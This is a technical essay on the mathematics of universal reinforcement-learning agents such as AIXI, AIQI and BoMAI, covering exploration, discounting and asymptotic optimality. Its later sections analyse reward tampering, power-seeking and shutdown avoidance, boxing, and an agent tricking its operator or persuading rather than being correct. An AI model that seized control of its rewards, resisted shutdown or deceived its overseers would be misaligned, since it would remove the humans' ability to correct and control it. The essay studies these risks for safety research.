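A Bayes-optimal agent, such as AIXI, maximises expected reward under its own mixture of environments. Suppose such an agent has γ = 0.95 and assigns a probability of 0.3 to the untried option being better. It declines to try the option because 0.3 is below the threshold. Its beliefs about the option and its horizon never change, so it declines in every later cycle too. If the option would have given a reward of 1, the agent loses 0.1 in every cycle.

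Trying the option once doesn't always prevent this. Suppose a good option pays 1 in 95 percent of cycles, a bad one never pays, and the agent considers both equally likely. At γ = 0.95 a trial is just worth it, since the option's probability of being good only has to exceed about 0.49. But a good option fails on its first trial 5 percent of the time. After a failure, the probability that the option is good drops to 1/21, and the agent never tries it again. Hutter notes that this can happen for any γ below 1, as shown by the known solutions to bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payouts.

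With quadratic weights, a second trial becomes worthwhile at cycle 378 and, if that fails too, a third at cycle 7,578. Each further failure multiplies the required age by about 20, but the agent always reaches that age, so it can try a good option as many times as necessary.

The agent may still put off a trial that is already worth making, because the cycle lost to the trial matters relatively less as the agent ages. In the original example with p = 0.1, from cycle 81 on a trial is better than never trying, but the best time is cycle 160 or 161. Because quadratic weights are time-consistent, the agent does carry out the trial then.

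### Self-optimising policies

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* formalises the hope that an agent will eventually learn. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward in each environment approaches that of the best policy for that environment. The main theorem is that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too.

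The proof is short. Take any self-optimising policy and call its shortfall in environment ν the difference between the best possible average reward there and its own. Multiply each shortfall by the weight of ν and add them up. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted value of all policies, so its weighted total of shortfalls can't be larger. Its shortfall in the true environment μ is one term of that total, so

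shortfall in μ ≤ (1/weight of μ) · (the other policy's weighted total).

The bound goes to zero as the other policy's shortfalls do. It may take a long time to become informative, because a true environment with a weight of 2^(−20) makes the bound about a million times larger.

The theorem needs a class of environments in which self-optimising policies exist. Ergodic Markov decision processes, where no mistake is irreversible, form such a class if the agent doesn't discount. If it does, its effective horizon must grow without limit. Quadratic weights meet this condition, but a fixed γ doesn't. Hutter adds that under quadratic weights the result also covers bandits and some environments that aren't Markov decision processes.

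The same work proves that the Bayes-optimal policy is always Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result holds for any class of environments, and even the agent that never tries the better option is Pareto-optimal, so we can infer little about learning from it.

### Heaven and hell

A growing horizon helps only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Consider two environments. In one, if the agent's first action is a, it goes to heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and if its first action is b, it goes to hell, where the reward is always 0. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The agent must choose its first action without knowing which environment it is in. If it chooses a with probability x, it reaches heaven with probability x in the first environment and 1 − x in the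 second, so in at least one of them it expects to lose at least half of the available value.

No discount sequence changes this, because a constant future reward of 1 or 0 has a normalised value of 1 or 0 under any weights. Bounding the total reward doesn't help either. If heaven gives rewards of 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, the agent still gets either all of the available reward or none of it.

Traps also limit how far patience can lower the threshold in the first example. If a failed trial leaves the agent with 0 forever, trying has value p and not trying has value 0.9, so the threshold is 0.9 for every discount and at every age. If only 1 percent of failed trials are traps, the threshold still can't fall below 0.083, however patient the agent is. This is the same as the threshold at γ = 0.99 without traps, because a 1 percent chance of never getting back to the known option has the same effect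 as a 1 percent discount.

### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, set a weaker standard for a policy. In each cycle, they compare the policy's normalised discounted value with the highest value any policy could achieve from the same history onwards. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if this gap goes to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over the first n cycles goes to zero as n grows. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of cycles they occupy goes to zero.

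Under both versions, an agent caught in a trap still counts as optimal, because no policy can do better from there and the gap is therefore zero. Lattimore and Hutter regret this but see no way to avoid it for agents that learn in non-ergodic environments.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that it isn't, because in some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other policy could succeed in all deterministic computable environments, where the history determines the next percept, and found that the answer depends on the discount.

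| Discount | Strongly optimal policy | Weakly optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | none | exists, but is incomputable |
| Quadratic | none | none |

To see why strong optimality fails, suppose that "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. At γ = 0.95, six cycles contain just over a quarter of the remaining weight, so a run of six downs would reduce the policy's value from 1/2 to 3/8 or less. A strongly optimal policy must therefore stop playing down six times in a row after some cycle T. Consider a second environment that is identical except that six downs in a row after cycle T unlock a reward of 1 for every later down. The policy never unlocks this reward and keeps earning at most 1/2, while always playing down is worth about 3/4. The same argument works for every computable discount if six is replaced by the number of cycles that contain a quarter of the remaining weight.

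Weak optimality allows occasional runs of suboptimal actions, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy for geometric weights that uses such runs to explore. The policy follows the best plan for the first environment, in a list of all environments in the class, that fits the history. In each cycle t it also has a probability of 1/t of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t cycles. Over the first million cycles, these bursts take up only about 100 cycles on average.

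The policy's choice of environment can only move down the list and can't pass the true one, so it eventually settles. Suppose it settles on a wrong environment whose best plan does badly in the true one. Following the right plan for one effective horizon would reveal the error. With geometric weights, the effective horizon has a fixed length, so each sufficiently long burst of exploration has the same positive chance of containing the right actions. There are infinitely many such bursts, so with probability 1 one of them reveals the error.

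For quadratic weights, Lattimore and Hutter use an environment where up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4. At age t, the agent may have to play down from cycle t to cycle 2t to test a possibility that matters to it. This puts its value more than 1/16 below the optimal value throughout the first half of the run, which is a quarter of the agent's life by cycle 2t. If the agent makes infinitely many such runs, the average gap between its value and the optimal value never goes to zero. If it eventually stops making them, it fails in a second environment where a run of that length unlocks a reward of 1, and the gap there is at least 1/8 in every cycle from then on.

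Quadratic weights thus make learning possible in ergodic decision processes but prevent it in the class of all computable environments. A trial in an ergodic bandit takes one cycle however old the agent is, while some computable environments require a test that gets longer as the agent ages. Lattimore and Hutter expect their positive result to extend to horizons that grow more slowly than log t, and their negative result to horizons that grow at least in proportion to t. They leave the cases in between open.

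These results don't show that geometric agents learn more. Each agent is judged by its own discount, so a short-sighted agent has less to learn. Suppose that taking the action "down" 1,000 times, for a reward of 1/4 each time, would unlock a reward of 1 forever. An agent with γ = 0.95 is judged optimal even if it never tries this, because its discount makes the later reward almost worthless. The quadratic agent fails under a standard that gives such distant rewards much more weight.

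The positive result is also far from practical. At γ = 0.95 and with natural logarithms, bursts don't cover the 90-cycle horizon for ε = 0.01 until about cycle 10³⁹. With two actions, a random burst then matches a given plan of 90 actions with probability 2^(−90). Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

They also show that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, whatever the discount. For each such policy, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the policy's and 0 otherwise, so the policy gets nothing although 1 is always available. They consider this less damaging than it sounds, since the environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats and the world isn't usually that adversarial.

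### A model-free universal agent

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a stronger guarantee for a different kind of agent, AIQI. AIXI predicts percepts and plans with those predictions, whereas AIQI is model-free, meaning it directly predicts how much discounted reward will follow each action over the next H cycles. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small fixed probability τ it acts at random instead. For any tolerance ε, AIQI's settings can be chosen so that its gap to the optimum eventually stays at or below ε.

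The guarantee requires AIQI's predictor to give positive weight to the true pattern of the agent's future rewards, which depends on how the agent itself will act. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that lets an agent predict its own behaviour and that of agents like it.

The result is consistent with the earlier impossibility theorem because Kim and Lee accept a gap of ε instead of requiring it to vanish, and they read the theorem as covering only deterministic policies. Randomness matters in the example with six downs. Suppose a policy plays down with probability t^(−1/6) in cycle t, and otherwise up. Its expected loss goes to zero, yet six downs in a row occur infinitely often, because their probability is about 1/t and these probabilities add up to infinity. The policy could therefore unlock the hidden reward without making a planned sacrifice.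 The proof for quadratic weights also assumes a deterministic policy, so it doesn't rule out a randomised one.

Kim and Lee's guarantee does depend on the discount. They first show that AIQI's one-step gap becomes small, where this is the most AIQI could gain by changing only its next action. To get from there to the gap for entire plans, they look L cycles ahead:

gap ≤ γᴸ + Σ γˡ · (expected one-step gap l cycles ahead), summed over l from 0 to L − 1.

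The term γᴸ covers everything after those L cycles. For ε = 0.1, it must be at most 0.02 for the proof to work. At γ = 0.95, this takes 77 cycles, whatever the agent's age. With quadratic weights, the corresponding term at age t is t/(t + L), which approaches 1 as the agent ages if L is fixed. Keeping it at or below 0.02 requires L to be at least 49t, or 49,000 cycles at age 1,000.

L can't simply grow with the agent's age. To control the one-step gaps l cycles ahead, the proof relies on random exploration to try any given sequence of l + 1 actions, but the guaranteed probability of this is only (τ / number of actions)^(l + 1). That bound is positive for a fixed L but shrinks towards zero if L keeps growing. AIQI's design also assumes fixed lengths. It learns from the rewards that followed its past actions, so it must wait H cycles for each result.

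Kim and Lee extend the theorem to any discount sequence in which each weight is eventually less than a fixed fraction λ < 1 of the one before, which keeps the effective horizon bounded. The extension excludes quadratic weights because the ratio of successive weights tends to 1. Discounts of this kind make the Bayes-optimal agent self-optimising in ergodic decision processes.

AIQI also isn't self-optimising when it has to learn from another policy's history. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, an episode gives a reward of 1 if every action is action 1, and a smaller reward, say 0.2, if the first action is something else. Starting with action 1 and then deviating gives no reward. Suppose the earlier policy kept to action 1 in only a tenth of the episodes it began that way. AIQI then estimates the value of starting with action 1 at 0.1 and avoids it, even though taking action 1 throughout would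 give a reward of 1. An agent with a model of the environment could work out that continuing with action 1 gives the higher reward.

### When the reward runs out

Lattimore and Hutter briefly consider replacing the discount with Legg and Hutter's bound on total reward. They write that "it is easy to see" that their positive theorem is lost and the negative ones still hold, but they give no proof. The answer depends on how the gap is measured, which they don't specify.

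The obvious measure of an agent's shortfall is the most reward it could still get, Rₜ, minus the reward it will get. Since total reward never exceeds 1, the reward it will get goes to zero with probability 1. The shortfall therefore tends to the same limit as Rₜ, and because it converges, weak and strong optimality are equivalent. An agent meets both exactly when Rₜ goes to zero.

An agent's gap can go to zero because the agent collects the reward, but also because it destroys the reward or because the environment offers less and less whatever the agent does. In the alternating-action environment, for example, an agent that repeats the same action forever gets no reward, but its gap still goes to zero because the available rewards keep halving.

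The plain difference isn't trivial in every environment. If the agent could take a single reward of 1 in any cycle but never does, the difference stays at 1. The negative result for computable deterministic policies also still holds, because an environment can give a single reward of 1 the first time the agent deviates from the policy.

But the other negative results don't hold. An incomputable policy can give every deterministic computable reward-summable environment infinitely many turns. On each turn, if the environment fits the history and has reward left, the policy follows a finite plan that would collect at least half of that reward, stopping early if a percept contradicts the environment. Each turn of the true environment at least halves Rₜ, so the gap goes to zero and the policy is strongly optimal. Exploration loses little reward in the long run because the agent can't lose more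 than 1 in total.

Lattimore and Hutter's claim does hold if the gap is measured as a fraction of Rₜ instead. Multiplying every reward in cycle k of their two environments for quadratic weights by 1/(k(k+1)) makes the totals bounded, and dividing by Rₜ cancels the shrinking of the rewards. A deterministic policy that keeps making long runs of downs fails in the environment without the hidden reward. One that stops making them loses at least a fifth of the remaining reward in the environment with the hidden reward, at every later age. A geometric agent avoids this problem because its discount makes long tests irrelevant. An agent that adds up rewards without weights faces environments with every computable reward schedule, including the 1/(k(k+1)) schedule used here.

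The relative gap also has problems. It is undefined once no reward is left, so it has to be set to zero by convention. It also has the same value whether an agent loses half of the total reward or half of the last billionth of it. The table compares three agents in the alternating-action environment.

| Agent | Share of total reward lost | Plain gap in the long run | Relative gap in the long run |
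|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its action | 100 percent | 0 | 1 |
| Alternates for 20 cycles, then stops | 0.0002 percent | 0 | 1 |
| Starts alternating in cycle 11 | 99.8 percent | 0 | 0 |

The relative gap measures whether the agent eventually acts well, which may be what a designer wants to know about learning. The agent that learned after almost all the reward had gone scores perfectly on it, while the one that collected nearly all the reward fails. If the aim is to collect reward, the shortfall from the first cycle onwards is a better measure, because it includes reward lost through both early ignorance and irreversible mistakes. No learning agent can make that shortfall small in every environment, as the heaven and hell example shows.

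## Is a short planning horizon a defect or a safeguard?

Legg and Hutter call limited farsightedness "not acceptable" in a definition of intelligence, because for every horizon some task needs a longer one. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design an agent to ignore everything after its current episode. Hutter co-wrote both papers, and they don't contradict each other. A measure of intelligence should give credit for success that takes a long time, but someone who builds an agent may want it to have no interest in some long projects, such as taking control of its own rewards.

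### What an agent will invest

Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per cycle. It can instead spend C cycles earning nothing, after which it gets 1 per cycle forever. If q is the share of the remaining weight that is left after those C cycles, investing has a normalised value of q, so it pays when q > 0.9. With geometric weights, q is γ^C, which gives

C < ln 0.9 / ln γ.

The agent therefore invests at most 2 cycles at γ = 0.95 and at most 105 at γ = 0.999. With quadratic weights, q is k/(k + C) in cycle k, so the agent invests at most about a ninth of its age.

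This calculation is the same whatever the agent does during the C cycles. The agent could be learning a skill its designer wants it to have, or taking control of the device that sends its rewards. At γ = 0.95 it turns down a three-cycle investment of either kind, so the short horizon is a defect in the first case and a safeguard in the second.

Many investments cost less than the agent's whole income. If the agent gives up only c per cycle while it prepares, investing pays when

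(0.9 − c)(1 − q) + q > 0.9, or q > c/(0.1 + c).

The table gives the longest preparation that pays.

| Reward given up per cycle | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.999 | Quadratic, cycle 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 cycles | 105 | 111 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 692 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 46 | 2,396 | 9,999 |
| 0 | any length | any length | any length |

The last row shows a problem with relying on a low γ for safety. At γ = 0.95, a preparation that takes 1,000 cycles and gives up no reward adds only about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ to the agent's value, but an exactly optimal agent still prefers it to doing nothing.

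A bound on total reward limits how much an agent can gain from an investment, but not how long it will wait for that gain. If the agent has collected 0.8 out of a possible 1 and expects another 0.15 by carrying on as before, an investment can add at most 0.05. Without a discount, the agent would still go unrewarded for a billion cycles to get that extra 0.05.

### Intervening in the provision of reward

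Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would have a reason to try to control its rewards. The agent they analyse has to learn its goal from its observations. Suppose a supervisor enters a 1 whenever a lake is clean. The agent could conclude that it is rewarded for the lake being clean, or for the 1 arriving. As long as the supervisor enters the numbers honestly, both explanations predict the same rewards. No observation can refute the second, because every reward the agent sees is one that arrived. An agent that finds the second explanation plausible has a reason to send itself a 1, whether or not the lake is clean.

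The argument requires an agent that plans over the long term. The 2022 paper therefore discusses myopia as one way to avoid the problem. It also discusses others, such as training an agent to imitate people, but Cohen and colleagues have concerns about all of them. In an essay for The Decoder, they write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion also requires the agent to be able to overpower people, and an incentive to do so isn't enough to show that it could.

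How much the horizon matters depends on what happens if an attempt to tamper with rewards fails. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per cycle without tampering. If tampering works, the agent earns 1 in that cycle and in every later one. If it fails, the agent earns 0 in that cycle and 0.9 in each cycle after that. With these payoffs, which are the same as in the earlier example of an untried option, an agent with γ = 0.95 tampers if the chance of success is above 31 percent, and one with γ = 0.999 does so if it is above 0.9 percent. If failure is a trap that pays 0 forever, the threshold is 90 percent for both agents, and a short horizon adds no protection.

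The 2019 paper claims that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to control its own reward, and that this follows straightforwardly from maximising reward. If AIXI discounts future reward, it also depends on how much reward AIXI must give up to gain that control. At γ = 0.95, an agent receiving a reward of 0.9 per cycle would not give up all of it for three cycles to take over, but it would give up 0.01 per cycle for up to 46 cycles.

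### The discount factor in power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study whether agents with many different goals would seek power. They use finite Markov decision processes in which each state has a fixed reward, and define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the highest discounted value the agent can get from s, and R(s) is the reward of s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The expectation is over possible reward functions, so power is the average normalised value of the best future available.

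Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, the power is 2/3, the expected larger of two draws. Neither value depends on γ. But if the other state always sends the agent straight back, the power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 for γ near 0 to 7/12 for γ near 1. It is higher for γ near 0 because a greedy agent values a one-cycle visit almost as much as a permanent move.

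At γ = 0 the agent compares only the next rewards. If a set of rewards is shuffled at random among the states, two actions that each lead to a single new state are therefore equally likely to be optimal, whatever lies beyond. Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal for every γ from 0 to 1, but only under a strict symmetry condition. The futures available after one action must contain a copy of those available after the other. "Tends" means that at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

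"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concludes that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. This conclusion rests on the more widely applicable of its theorems, which covers only agents that maximise long-run average reward, the limiting case in which the discount factor γ is 1. Because power changes continuously with γ, an action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 also does so for γ close enough to 1. The paper leaves open how often such actions are optimal at those discount factors. It offers only as a conjecture the claim that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

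An example shows what can happen in between. An agent can shut down, which gives some reward x in every later cycle, or keep running. If it keeps running, it passes through L states without any choice, then picks the best of nine further states and stays there. All rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Running is better when x is below its normalised value, and since x is uniform, the probability of this equals the expected normalised value of running:

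(1 − γᴸ)/2 + 0.9γᴸ = 0.5 + 0.4γᴸ.

For γ near 1, about 90 percent of reward functions favour running. If the choice is 90 cycles away, the share is 87 percent at γ = 0.999 and 50.4 percent at γ = 0.95. If the choice is one cycle away, the share is 88 percent even at γ = 0.95. So a low discount factor does little to stop the agent from seeking power it can get quickly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly suggests that greedier agents might gather short-term power and patient ones long-term power.

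These theorems don't apply directly to universal agents, whose environments can depend on the whole history and have infinitely many states. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, but have not proved that they do.

### An agent that plans for one episode

In their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues give no weight to rewards after the current episode. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), acts in episodes of m cycles. At the start of each episode, it selects the environment it considers most probable, instead of averaging over all of them as AIXI does. It then follows the policy that maximizes the expected undiscounted sum of rewards up to the end of the episode.

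In the investment example, such an agent with n cycles left invests if n − C > 0.9n, or C < n/10. With 1,000 cycles left, it would invest up to 99 cycles. But it has no reason to make an investment that yields rewards only after the episode, even if the preparation takes no cycles. The episode boundary therefore removes the incentive to prepare for later rewards, while a low γ only weakens it. However, being indifferent to what happens after the episode doesn't give the agent a reason to leave the world alone.

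For the boundary to work, the agent must not be able to benefit within an episode from affecting the outside world. BoMAI therefore runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types in observations and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the agent gets a reward of 0 for the remaining cycles and the episode ends before the door opens. By the time the operator can do anything outside, the agent has already received all of the episode's rewards.

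Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this reasoning. The rewards are stored in a computer's memory, and the agent might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes them. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, "my reward is what the operator typed" and "my reward is what the memory contains" fit the agent's experience equally well. Under the second hypothesis, events after the episode can still change its reward. The episode boundary therefore removes the incentive only if the agent's model of the world rules out such later changes.

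One proposed solution is a prior that penalises memory. Each environment program has a limited number of memory cells for calculations during an episode, and unlimited memory between episodes. Each extra cell multiplies the program's starting weight by a number β below 1. A program can save memory by leaving the outside world frozen until the episode ends, and an agent that believes the outside world is frozen sees no benefit in changing it.

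Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1. The proof assumes that:

- the true environment is among those the agent considers;
- any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one;
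- nobody has tampered with the computer.

The argument depends mostly on the memory assumption. The empirical support for this assumption is that memory use rose with the size of the environment among better-than-median programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks. Cohen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and it falls short of showing that modeling a room takes less memory than modeling the room and the world outside.

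The theorem also does not establish when the agent becomes safe. For the period before it does, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A human mentor can demonstrate this in some of the first episodes.

*Open Problems with Myopia* raises a different worry about time limits. Suppose an action lowers an agent's reward by 1 in this episode and raises it by 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about this episode should refuse. But if it expects to make the same choice in every episode, it might treat taking the action now as evidence that it also took it last time, and count a net gain of 9. BoMAI as defined would not reason this way, because its history already contains what it did in the previous episode. The worry applies to agents that use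 a different decision theory.

### Tasks the agent gives up

BoMAI can still become very capable within an episode. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, notes that the random exploration sometimes used in stationary environments fails in general ones. BoMAI instead explores by letting the mentor choose the actions for whole episodes. It does this more often when it expects to learn more from them, and less and less often over time. If the true environment and the mentor's policy are among those BoMAI considers, its expected reward per episode eventually at least matches the mentor's, to within any chosen margin.

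BoMAI's short horizon rules out any task whose success the operator can't recognise before the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues suggest that BoMAI could propose groundbreaking cancer research, since the proposal itself fits in an episode. But the trial that would show whether a treatment works doesn't fit, so the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They suggest using a later episode to ask for the best argument against the proposal. Because the agent doesn't plan beyond the current episode, the operator has to reward each step according to how much it is likely to help in the end.

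The agent also has no reason to protect later episodes. It would accept an extra 0.01 now even if that ruined every reward in the next episode, and it would regret the trade once that episode began. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, its weights are time-inconsistent, because the next episode counts for nothing until it starts. Consistent weights could not make the agent ignore an episode beforehand and still work in it later, because an episode with no weight now would also have none once it began.
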